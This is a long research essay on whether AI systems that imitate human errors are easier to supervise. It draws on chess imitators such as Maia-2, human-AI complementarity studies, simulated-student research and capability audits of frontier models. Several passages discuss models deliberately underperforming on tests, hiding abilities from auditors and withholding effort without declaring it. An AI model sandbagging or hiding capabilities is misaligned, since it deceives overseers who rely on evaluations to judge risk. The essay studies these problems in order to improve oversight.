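The most dangerous cases may be those in which the person and the aid make the same mistake from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot measure reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice, since there is nothing to change. If both are wrong, the error usually survives, and the standard measures of over-reliance don't count it. On questions with two possible answers, a fuller estimate of the miss rate is

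miss rate = s + (1 − s) × a

Here s is the share of the system's errors that the person would have made anyway, and a is the chance that someone who started with the right answer gives it up. This assumes people never reconsider a wrong answer that the system agrees with. Using invented figures, suppose s is 60% and a is 30% for a human-like aid, and both are 10% for an aid with the opposite errors. The person then misses 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%, of the human-like aid's errors and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of the other aid's. In this example, most of the gap comes from errors the person would have made without any advice.

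A system that agrees with a mistake can also make people less open to correction from elsewhere. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct AI advice overall, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. A second opinion may therefore be much less useful to a supervisor after a system prone to the same mistakes has confirmed their first answer.

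In all these studies, people used AI to help with their own answers. Someone supervising an agent often sees only its finished work and may never form an independent opinion, so they could miss errors at a quite different rate. No newer experiment appears to have varied how human-like an agent's errors are while people supervised it.

### What people add to a machine's judgement

If people and machines make different errors, combining their judgements should beat either alone, a benefit called complementarity. Imitating human errors reduces this benefit, because a supervisor who makes exactly the same errors as the AI won't catch them. Anthis and colleagues similarly argue that if a person and an AI know the same facts, the pair may do no better on a test than either would alone.

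So far, the practical gains from complementarity have been small. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, someone who always knew whether to use the human answer or Sonnet's would have been right 78.0% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more often than Sonnet alone. Real selection rules relied on signals such as how confident the model and the raters were. The paper tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–model pairings. Even the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone.

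Xu and colleagues found that accuracy was 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone and 69.3% for people and the model combined, a gain of 0.4 points that their study was too small to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The participants were members of the public, and experts might add more.

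Showing raters a model's answers made them less accurate on the questions it got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared unaided raters with raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. The aided raters did 7.3 points better on questions that Sonnet got right, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, against 36.7% for unaided raters. In another version, Gemini divided each question into parts and usually filled in answers to them. Raters' accuracy on questions the model got wrong was 21.8% with this help, against 36.2% without it.

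The same pattern appeared on a task much closer to real supervision. Unaided raters missed 10.3% of an AI agent's unsafe plans. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers missed 18.8%, and those who worked with Gemini missed 15.1%. The study compared groups and did not establish that the assistance caused the difference. But Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

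Supervisors who see a system's answers first tend to adopt its mistakes, so a system can share its supervisor's blind spots even if it has not learned to imitate people. Collecting the supervisor's judgement before showing them the system's answer would help to prevent this, but it would do little about mistakes that both make independently, which are the ones that imitating people adds.

### Unfamiliar errors and convincing ones

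Bowkis and colleagues expect automated safety research to suffer from both unfamiliar errors and convincing ones. Naming a file "scheming_test.py" is an obvious example of an unfamiliar error, because the name reveals the test's purpose. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent might give away a test's purpose through details that no human reviewer would check. Convincing errors come from training on human approval, and more of that training could make them harder to find.

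These warnings are consistent, since a reviewer can miss an error by never looking or by looking and seeing nothing wrong. But the remedies differ. Once someone discovers the file-name problem, a team can add it to a checklist so that even an inattentive reviewer can catch it. A flawed argument that every reviewer finds convincing is much harder to deal with, because adding reviewers does little if they share the same bias. Bowkis and colleagues list biases common to human reviewers among the reasons why errors in research findings can be correlated. They also expect agents to produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. They do not estimate how often either kind of error would occur.

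Errors that people fail to spot aren't necessarily human-like, and people make many mistakes that a colleague would catch at a glance, such as typos and undefended chess pieces. An AI that imitates people faithfully makes these mistakes too, whereas training for approval tends to remove them. If an imitator and an approval-trained system made the same number of errors, reviewers would probably miss fewer of the imitator's. This favours imitation, although the imitator might make more errors in total.

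### Repairing an error after noticing it

A reviewer who notices an error may still fail to fix it, or may damage something that was right. If m is the miss rate and f is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer fails to repair, then

errors remaining = original errors × (m + (1 − m) × f) + new errors the reviewer introduces

With 100 errors, m = 20% and f = 25%, the reviewer misses 20 errors and fails to fix 20 of the 80 they catch, so 40 remain even if the reviewer adds no new ones. These figures are also invented.

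Research on translation comes closest to measuring the parts separately. In *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality …?*, Li and Daems (2025) had 16 student translators revise translations by a person and by a neural system. They adjusted the texts so that every version contained eight errors of the same total severity. Two professional translators then classed each original error as corrected, missed or inadequately corrected, and recorded changes to passages that had been correct. Each revision's score was the total severity of the errors corrected minus that of the errors introduced, divided by that of all the original errors. A student who corrected errors worth 10 of the 14 severity points and introduced errors worth 3 would score (10 − 3)/14, or 50%.

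Li and Daems found that revision quality depended on the type of text and on whether the students believed a person or a machine had translated it. They also describe a 2020 study by Daems and Macken that misled some professional translators about who had produced the text. The translators changed the most, and improved the text the most, when revising a machine translation they believed to be human.

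That result partly supports Schneier and Sanders, because people did better when they treated a machine's work as they would a colleague's. But a machine made the errors, so the benefit came from what the translators believed. Supervisors might get some of that benefit by holding the system to the same standards as a colleague, even if its mistakes aren't human-like. It is an open question whether this works when they know the author is a machine.

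*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 code review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could equally mean that the errors were harder to repair, that reviewers were more suspicious, or that the AI had taken on different work.

Human-like errors may also be harder to repair in some cases. A club player who realises that 5...Nxd5 is a mistake still has to find 5...Na5, and players who choose the capture often don't know the alternative. Similarly, a supervisor who would have made the same mistake as the system may not know the right answer. By contrast, anyone can rename "scheming_test.py" once they see the problem. Many human errors are lapses, however, and someone who knows the right answer can repair those as soon as they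 notice them.

A direct test would give supervisors human-like and alien errors, matched in number and severity, then count how many of each kind they noticed and how many they corrected. No published study appears to have done this. Li and Daems matched the number and severity of errors, but they compared human with machine translations and did not control how human-like the machine's errors were.

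## Does a model that plays weakly lack the knowledge to play well?

When a club player leaves a knight where the opponent can simply take it, a coach usually concludes that the player didn't see the threat. Maia-2 also loses pieces this way when its rating is set low. A supervisor who reasoned the same way would conclude that Maia-2 cannot recognise such threats, and would see no need to prepare for the possibility that it can.

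Jiao and colleagues tested that conclusion. A low rating setting might remove knowledge from the network's calculations, or it might leave the knowledge there but keep it from affecting the move. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody can list exactly what a beginner in trigonometry, for example, does and doesn't know. In chess, a short program can work out from the board whether a knight is under threat, and researchers can check whether the network's internal numbers contain the same fact.

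### Positions where only the rating changes the move

The researchers ran Maia-2 on each position at all 11 of its rating categories, giving both players the same rating each time. They kept the positions in which it chose a worse move at low ratings, switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating and never switched back. Of these 2.28 million positions, the experiments used only the 1.15 million in which the move at the lowest rating was a blunder. The board and the network's weights stay the same, so only the rating can explain why the move changes.

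Such positions are a minority. In an earlier test by Tang and colleagues, Maia-2 switched to the best move in this way in about 22% of positions. If half of those switches also start from a blunder, the experiments cover roughly one position in nine. In many other positions, Maia-2 misses the best move at every rating, and the experiments provide no evidence that it has knowledge it isn't using there.

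### Reading concepts from the network's internal numbers

Maia-2 has two attention blocks. Jiao and colleagues averaged the network's internal state after each one into a list of 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact about the board from such a list. It computes

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b

and answers yes if the score is positive. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to example positions, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A probe can only add up weighted numbers. If it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work of detecting the fact.

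The facts were 172 yes-or-no chess concepts. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, with one concept for each square and each side. The rest cover things like forks, pins, king safety and whether a player still has both bishops. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

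Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, block and rating category, 3,784 in all. They trained each one on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. On new positions, accuracy averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a given concept, accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting; its standard deviation across ratings averaged 0.57 percentage points.

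Training a separate probe at each rating could miss a change in how the network stores a concept, because each probe adapts to its own rating. Jiao and colleagues therefore also tested each probe at the other ratings without retraining it, and average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. Probes trained at the highest rating category were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest. A low rating changes the network's internal numbers somewhat, but probes can still read the concepts from them in much the same way.

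In Maia-2, the rating first takes effect at the attention stage. The probes show that this stage mostly keeps these concepts at low ratings, though it could have discarded them.

At low rating settings, Maia-2 does seem to discard some broader judgements. When Tang and colleagues probed the model, they recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position better at high settings than at low ones. They also recovered it less well after the attention stage than before it, which they suggest may be an adjustment for the imperfections of human players. How well they could recover simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, did not depend on the rating in this way. So at a low setting, Maia-2 may well represent who is winning less accurately by the time it selects a move, while still representing that a knight is under attack.

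The 172 concepts also describe only the current position. In the opening from the first section, after 5.exd5, the black knight that White's pawn attacks has one attacker and one defender, as does the weak pawn on f7. By the definition used here, neither is under threat. 5...Nxd5 is dangerous because White can then sacrifice a knight, and no probe tested for anything of that kind. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to later work.

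### Getting the better move from a low setting

A network can contain a fact without using it in its decisions, so successful probes alone don't show that Maia-2 could have played better at a low rating. To test whether it could, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters and turns the 1,024 numbers after the second block into a score for each move. They left everything before that layer unchanged, so at a given rating that part of the network processed each position exactly as before. The new layer learned to pick the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating.

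On new positions, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting, so it is weak evidence of how Maia-2 plays in general. The 82.8% is more informative because an output layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. The network's calculations at low rating settings must therefore have contained enough information to pick out the better move.

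The new layer was trained on examples from every rating, so it might have learned to correct for the low ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore trained another set of layers using only the network's states at the highest rating. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time when the rating was set below 1200.

In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues left Maia-2's weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite Maia-2's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active in any one position. They found the features that best indicated each concept, multiplied up to 20 of them by between 2 and 20, and let Maia-2 finish its calculation with the altered numbers. This is a little like telling a player that a piece is in danger without saying what to do about it. Amplifying these features raised the share of best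 moves at ratings below 1200 to 42.7%, whereas amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

| Rating setting | Unchanged Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
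| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying the features changed how well the probes could detect the concepts by less than a percentage point on average. The moves improved because the concepts had more influence on them. At the ratings where the unchanged Maia-2 missed the best move, it failed to act on the relevant concept 93.7% of the time, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. With a retrained output layer, that rate fell to 4.1%, and the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

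To get these gains, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. On positions about other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original layer at every setting from 1200 up. This rules out the explanation that retraining produced a better general player. It also means nobody has turned Maia-2 at a setting of 1100 into a 2000-rated player by changing its output layer.

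The selection of positions probably also raised the scores. Each concept's layer was trained and tested only on positions where the best move dealt with that concept. The layer for threats against a piece on e5, for example, could therefore score well partly by learning to favour moves that involve e5, although it still had to choose the right one. Someone who didn't know in advance which concept mattered would presumably recover fewer good moves.

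So the coach's explanation is usually wrong for Maia-2 in these positions. The network detects the threat but moves as if it hadn't, because people at the chosen rating tend to move that way. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is the only mechanism behind its weak play, and the finding about overall evaluation suggests that some loss of information also contributes.

The knowledge probably survives partly because Maia-2 uses a single set of weights for players of every rating. Predicting strong players' moves requires detecting threats, and training on weak players' games does little to remove that ability. The original Maia network for players rated 1100 was never trained to predict stronger players, so the same experiment on that network might give a different result.

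### What weak play tells an auditor

Raising Maia-2's rating setting is enough to reveal knowledge it doesn't use at a low setting, so an auditor doesn't need a probe. On the selected positions, the unchanged network finds the best move 14% of the time at settings below 1200 and 89% of the time between 1800 and 1999. Someone who had tested only the low setting would have badly underestimated it. A test shows that a system can do at least this well under the tested conditions, but showing that it can't do better under others takes further evidence.

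Maia-2 still predicts human moves at its highest rating setting, so its strength there doesn't establish the maximum it can reach. Search and a lower sampling temperature have each made other chess imitators much stronger. An audit of such a system should therefore vary the rating, the temperature and the amount of search, though it may still miss a change that nobody has thought to try.

Jiao and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models, varying conditions such as the developer's instructions, any role the model has been asked to play and the wording of the user's request. They add that their experiments don't show that language models work the way Maia-2 does, or that a model that gives a weak answer is deliberately trying to hide something.

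Judgements about AI safety already rely heavily on estimates of what AI systems can't do. In a 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found strong reassurance, based partly on tests of the model's abilities, against harms that would require long, highly reliable work while evading detection. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that newer models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

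Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, they agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and its training against unintended goals, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Good safeguards would matter whatever a model could do, but underestimating its ability directly weakens a case for safety that rests mainly on limited ability.

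Setting an upper limit on a model's ability is hard even when the model seems to be trying its best. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model previously evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not determine from these tasks how much more it could do. Relying also on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines another part of Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a small underestimate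 of its ability could lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that it has not crossed it.

The chess results do not show that these assessments are wrong. The assessed models were not trained to copy people of limited skill, and their users constantly try to get their best work, so users have many chances to notice a strong ability. They would have far fewer with an AI built to work like an average employee. Months of ordinary use would show how well it imitates that employee but very little about what else it could do, so its developer would have to collect that evidence separately.

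### Declared weakness and hidden underperformance

Jiao and colleagues point to research showing that language models can deliberately do badly on tests and hide what they can do. At least one developer, Anthropic, forbids this. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to secretly withhold effort on their tasks and to make clear when they decline all or part of one. It also considers it a form of dishonesty to pass off a watered-down result as a real attempt.

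A rule of this kind allows imitation. If someone asks for an opponent rated 1200, the task is to play at that level, and stronger play would be a worse answer. If the same person asks for the best move in a position and gets a 1200-rated player's choice with no warning, the system has withheld effort. The move could be identical in both cases, but the person's request and their belief about what they received are different.

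When a system's imitation is declared, the supervisor knows that it is playing below its strength and can raise the setting to see what changes. An auditor facing hidden underperformance doesn't know that the system can do better. Its ability might appear only under conditions that the auditor never tries, in which case weak results on every test would look like a real limit.

A declaration may also fail to reach everyone who uses the output. Suppose one team sets an imitator to the level of a junior analyst and passes its reports to another team without mentioning the setting. The second team would mistake the reports for the system's best work, although nobody meant to deceive them. The setting would need to accompany the output, much as a chess program's level appears beside its name.

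Declared imitation also makes auditing harder, because the imitation could explain any particular mistake. As an invented example, suppose an imitator is meant to blunder on 10% of its moves and something unintended raises this to 11%. To have an 80% chance of catching the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor would need to check about 5,700 moves. If the intended rate were 0.1%, the auditor would need to check at most 300 to catch the same increase of one percentage point.

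The developer of a chess imitator can find faults faster by reading the probabilities that the network gives to each move instead of waiting for it to play. In a position that many people have faced, the developer could quickly spot a blunder whose probability is far above the share of players who chose it. This comparison requires enough records of human choices, and it would miss a fault outside the network, such as one in the code that samples a move from those probabilities.

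## Does the method carry over from chess to language models and other work?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess as a test case because it has superhuman programs, vast records of games and players with a wide range of skill. They were also thinking of high-stakes work by human specialists, such as medicine, law, hiring and lending.

Those conditions are enough to train an imitator, but checking the result also requires a way to grade each decision. Dziwniel and Lu needed Stockfish's scores to find that their model, which was not given the clock, blundered less often than hurried people do.

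The system has to be at least as able as the people it imitates, but it doesn't have to be superhuman. If it is weaker than they are, it also makes mistakes of its own, as when Allie without search lost pieces in ways that strong players don't.

| Work | System at least as able as the people | Recorded decisions in context | Measured range of skill | Grade for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
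| Chess | Yes | Billions of moves | Ratings | Engine scores |
| Reading medical images | For some kinds of scan | Many, but few readers per scan | Rarely on a common scale | Biopsy or follow-up, in some cases |
| Programming contests | For most contestants | Every submission, including failures | Ratings | Automatic tests of the whole program |
| Everyday software work | For many tasks | Mostly finished code | No common scale | Tests and later bug reports, in part |
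| Open-ended advice | Depends on the question | Mostly private | None | Seldom an agreed answer |

In medical imaging, the main difficulty is that serious errors are rare and slow to be discovered. Suppose that 6 scans in 1,000 show a cancer, and that a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and misses a fifth of the cancers. The radiologist would miss six cancers a year, about as many serious mistakes as a weak chess player might make in a few games. Some of the missed cancers would be discovered only years later, and any that were never discovered would enter the training data as correct readings. A developer could pool many radiologists' work, but would then need to know how skilled each one is.

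Programming contests come much closer to chess. Sites such as Codeforces rate their contestants, keep their failed submissions and test each program automatically. But the tests grade a whole program, not each of the many decisions in it. Everyday software work is harder to imitate because programmers usually fix their slips before they share their code, so public code leaves out many of the mistakes a supervisor would see. Research on programming students avoids this problem by using records of their work in progress. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that such studies typically train language models on these records, either real or simulated.

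Open-ended advice is the clearest case where the method doesn't carry over, because a developer who can't grade the advice can't tell a human-like error from a difference of opinion. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, for example, two competent advisers may disagree, and the outcome may not show who was right.

### Go

The nearest success outside chess is in Go, another board game in which programs outplay everyone. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a separate network that predicts human moves. According to Carlson, its predictions take into account the players' strength and era. Users can set it to predict amateurs ranked from 20 kyu, roughly a beginner, to 9 dan, or professionals in a chosen year. KataGo can also combine this network with its full-strength search to play in a human style.

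The chess models described so far have no setting for the era. Go players changed their openings after studying superhuman programs, so a network that imitates the professionals of 2010 would make choices that today's professionals have learned to avoid. A supervisor who learned the game recently might find some of those choices strange. Any imitator makes the errors of the period its training data came from, so developers would have to update it as people's habits change.

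Carlson's Go tests measured how well a model predicts moves. They don't show whether KataGo's network blunders as often as players of the chosen rank, or in the same positions. And because Go meets all the conditions as fully as chess does, success in Go is little evidence that the method would work in areas that don't meet them.

### Telling a language model to act as a learner

A developer who wants a language model to perform at a given level of skill can try just asking it to. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from education, where simulated pupils would help to train teachers and try out exam questions.

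In *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions*, Benedetto, Aradelli and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to answer multiple-choice questions as a student of a given level. Its accuracy on science and English reading exams rose with the level, but the prompt did not work well with other models, including GPT-4. In a follow-up, *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues say that this kind of role-play had shown only limited agreement with real students' answers. Their own method, which puts examples in the prompt, improved the match.

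In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of 11 models with American pupils' results in a national assessment. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

In a larger comparison, language models told to role-play a pupil made far fewer mistakes than real pupils. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 to questions about short texts. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and added that the student might not always be right. The pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, and the more capable version in each model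 family was further from the pupils. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those notes alone. In another, it saw the question first and noted two facts that seemed relevant. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3, one of the models. The last column shows how closely the questions each group found hard matched those the pupils found hard, where 1 would be a perfect match.

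| Who answered | Gap from the pupils' average score | Correlation with question difficulty for pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Other pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| Llama, told to act as a fifth-grader | 27.9 points | 0.24 |
| Llama, four facts from the text | 3.7 points | 0.30 |
| Llama, two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.46 |

With four facts per question, Llama made nearly the right number of mistakes, but often on the wrong questions. Random guessing did better at this, probably because questions with fewer options are easier for everyone. With two facts, Llama's mistakes were on the right questions somewhat more often, but it made far too few. Neither version came close to the other pupils on both measures.

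Balog and Bakken also tried changing the model's correct answers to wrong ones at random until its average score matched the pupils'. Its errors then had almost no relation to which questions the pupils found hard. The random draw that weakens Stockfish has much the same fault.

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its experiments, three language models received profiles of what a student had and had not mastered in algebra. With seven existing methods, the models scored within 14 percentage points of the maximum regardless of the profile. The paper's own method decides whether an answer will be right before the model writes it, so accuracy follows the profile. One of the existing methods had the same error rate as the new method, and the two could be distinguished only by measuring where the errors fell.

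### What goes wrong in a conversation

A supervisor usually deals with a system over many exchanges, which gives an imitation more chances to fail. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each assigned a set of misconceptions. A real pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, and so get 53 for 84 − 37 and 43 for 62 − 25. A teacher who notices the pattern can predict the next wrong answer. If a simulated pupil makes this mistake on the first problem but solves the second correctly, it has broken the pattern.

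All 130 conversations contained at least one departure from the assigned profile, so we can't tell from them how common such departures are. The simulated pupil knew too much in 37% of the departures in a lesson on addition, 67% in one on subtraction and 55% in one on science. In a further 8% to 12%, it recognised its own misconception or learned from the conversation when it was supposed to do neither.

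The researchers then repeated the teacher's remarks that had come just before such a slip. The original model, GPT-5.3-chat, broke its profile again 62% of the time when they gave it the subtraction remarks as single questions, and 70% to 90% of the time when they included the earlier conversation in various forms. In the science lesson, including the conversation raised the rate from 22% to between 33% and 47%. Testing the imitation with isolated questions would therefore underestimate how often it fails in use.

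Here the more capable models generally kept to the profile better, whereas Balog and Bakken found that more capable models imitated pupils worse. The instructions may explain the difference, because a capable model can follow a detailed list of misconceptions but has to guess what a child in a given school grade would get wrong. The choice of cases may also have favoured the other models, because the test used only cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, and in conversation it was associated with slightly more slips.

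The reasoning a model gives with its answer can also be unrealistic. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' reasoning with recordings of real learners talking through problems. The models' reasoning was too coherent, too wordy and too focused on the solution, and the models overestimated how often the learners would succeed. A supervisor reading such reasoning would see little of the hesitation that can warn of a mistake.

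### Why chess imitators do better

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this problem the competence paradox, because developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to simulate someone with partial knowledge. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a solution method it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. They want developers to specify what a simulated student knows, where its errors come from and whether it can learn, which an instruction to act like a fifth-grader does not do. The student should then apply each misconception consistently and otherwise behave normally.

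The paper reports no experiments, and chess suggests that retained knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When set to a low skill level, Maia-2 still detects threats that it then ignores, yet it imitates weak players fairly well. The important difference is probably that Maia-2 learned from millions of weak players' moves, while a prompted language model has only a description of the people it is meant to imitate.

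Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this explanation in *StudentSim*. They trained language models on the records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics, first on many people's work and then on one person's. These models resembled the learners more closely than a prompted GPT-5.4 did in all three subjects. In chess, they matched 51% of a player's moves, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia-2.

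This took far fewer records than the original Maia networks needed. The shared stage used 100,000 examples in chess, 23,400 in mathematics and 7,800 in writing, and the individual stage used 1,000, 153 and 73 per person, respectively. Starting with a model that is already competent in the subject evidently greatly reduces the number of records needed.

But Yang and colleagues measured success differently across subjects. In chess and mathematics, they checked whether the model gave the same answer as the learner to the same problem. In writing, they compared only the overall error rate and the kinds of error, so a model could do well even if it made its mistakes in sentences the learner would get right.

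Unlike Maia-2, their models can also follow corrections given in words. When given a tutor's explanation of a chess mistake, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This would be useful in a supervised system, but the test did not measure whether the real player would have accepted the same advice.

Training a model to imitate people produces different errors from prompting it to do so. *SWIM* (2026) compares essays by language models with essays by students. A prompted model imitated weak writers mainly by adding spelling and capitalisation mistakes to overly simple sentences. A model trained on students' essays reproduced their sentence structure but still wrote too smoothly. Someone who learned to check the prompted model's essays by looking for misspellings would be badly prepared to check a real weak writer's.

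Some researchers adjust the model while it writes. Guo, Shi and Li (2026) propose this in *LLMs Are Too Smart to Be Average*. Jiao and colleagues cite that paper and the 2024 exam study as evidence that simulated novices may still reason like experts. *PS²* (2026) blends the output of a strong model with that of a model trained to make students' errors. This blend is a little like Allie's mixture of a weak and a strong vector, and both depend on a realistic example of weak performance.

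Another option is to simulate weaker students with a less capable model. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that highly capable models overestimate low-ability students, and it assigns different models to different students. But a weak model may get the same score as a child while making different mistakes, just as early copies of Leela don't play like human beginners.

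### When a good theory can replace records

Prompts can work well if they describe how people reason. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) began with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and so on. Stopping after one or two steps of this reasoning is a familiar human limitation.

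Researchers instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths and chose the mixture of copies that best fit a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested the mixture against the choices of 4,500 people in 1,500 new games, drawn at random from 883,320 they had constructed. On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices about 1.5 times the probability that GPT-4o assigned them without the instructions. It also predicted those choices better than the standard game-theoretic solution did.

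A developer may need few records where a well-tested theory explains why people go wrong. A prompt that merely fits the data is much less useful. Manning and Horton give the example of telling an agent to offer a random amount between $6 and $9, which might match how people share $20 but makes no sense when they have only $5. However, their agents predict the distribution of choices in a population, and no one in the study supervised an agent.

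### Assistant training makes models less human-like

Companies usually build language models in two stages. A base model learns to continue text written by people, and post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. The first stage resembles Maia's training. Post-training rewards good answers, so it might remove human-like behaviour.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one task, the models answered as individual Americans, sometimes as members of a stated political or religious group. To match the real distribution of answers, 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have to change, compared with 37% to 46% of the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models also gave much more repetitive answers and exaggerated the differences between groups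 about twofold.

The base models were still not very accurate. Spreading the answers equally over the four options would have given an error of 27%, and the base models did better than this in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat the equal spread in 20 of 21 comparisons on another measure, which gives credit for answers close to the right one on an ordered scale.

When the researchers asked directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option, the post-trained versions generally gave more accurate estimates. A model can therefore predict how people answer without answering as they do. These were questions of opinion, without right answers or levels of skill, so the results may not apply to mistakes.

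*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that, across model families and sizes, base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, but the gap grew with each generation of Qwen models.

### Learning from the spread of human answers

A system can learn from human disagreement without acting on it. Image classifiers normally learn from one correct label per picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs and trained classifiers on the full spread of labels, using the same form of penalty as Maia. If 35 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 15 call it a dog, the classifier learns to give "cat"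 a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%.

The classifiers' uncertainty became more like people's. They also did better on pictures from other collections and were harder to fool with small changes designed to mislead them. Collecting so many judgements is expensive. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) needed fewer people because they asked each one for probabilities. Their classifiers performed about as well, although each judgement took longer.

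These gains don't come from making human mistakes. The classifier still answers "cat" every time it sees the blurred picture, whereas three people in ten say "dog". A chess imitator at a low temperature behaves similarly. Both experiments measured the classifiers' performance, but neither tested whether a supervisor could better predict their errors or catch more of them. The experiments also didn't measure the participants' skill, so the method can't be set to imitate a novice or an expert.

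The same approach could perhaps work in medical imaging, with several radiologists reading each scan. If a system reported a 30% chance that radiologists would disagree about a scan, its supervisor would know to check that scan, and the system would not have to misread three scans in ten to give the warning.

### Copying what people wrongly believe

Early language models already repeated some human mistakes on factual questions, which they could learn by imitating human writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they imitated human writing more closely.

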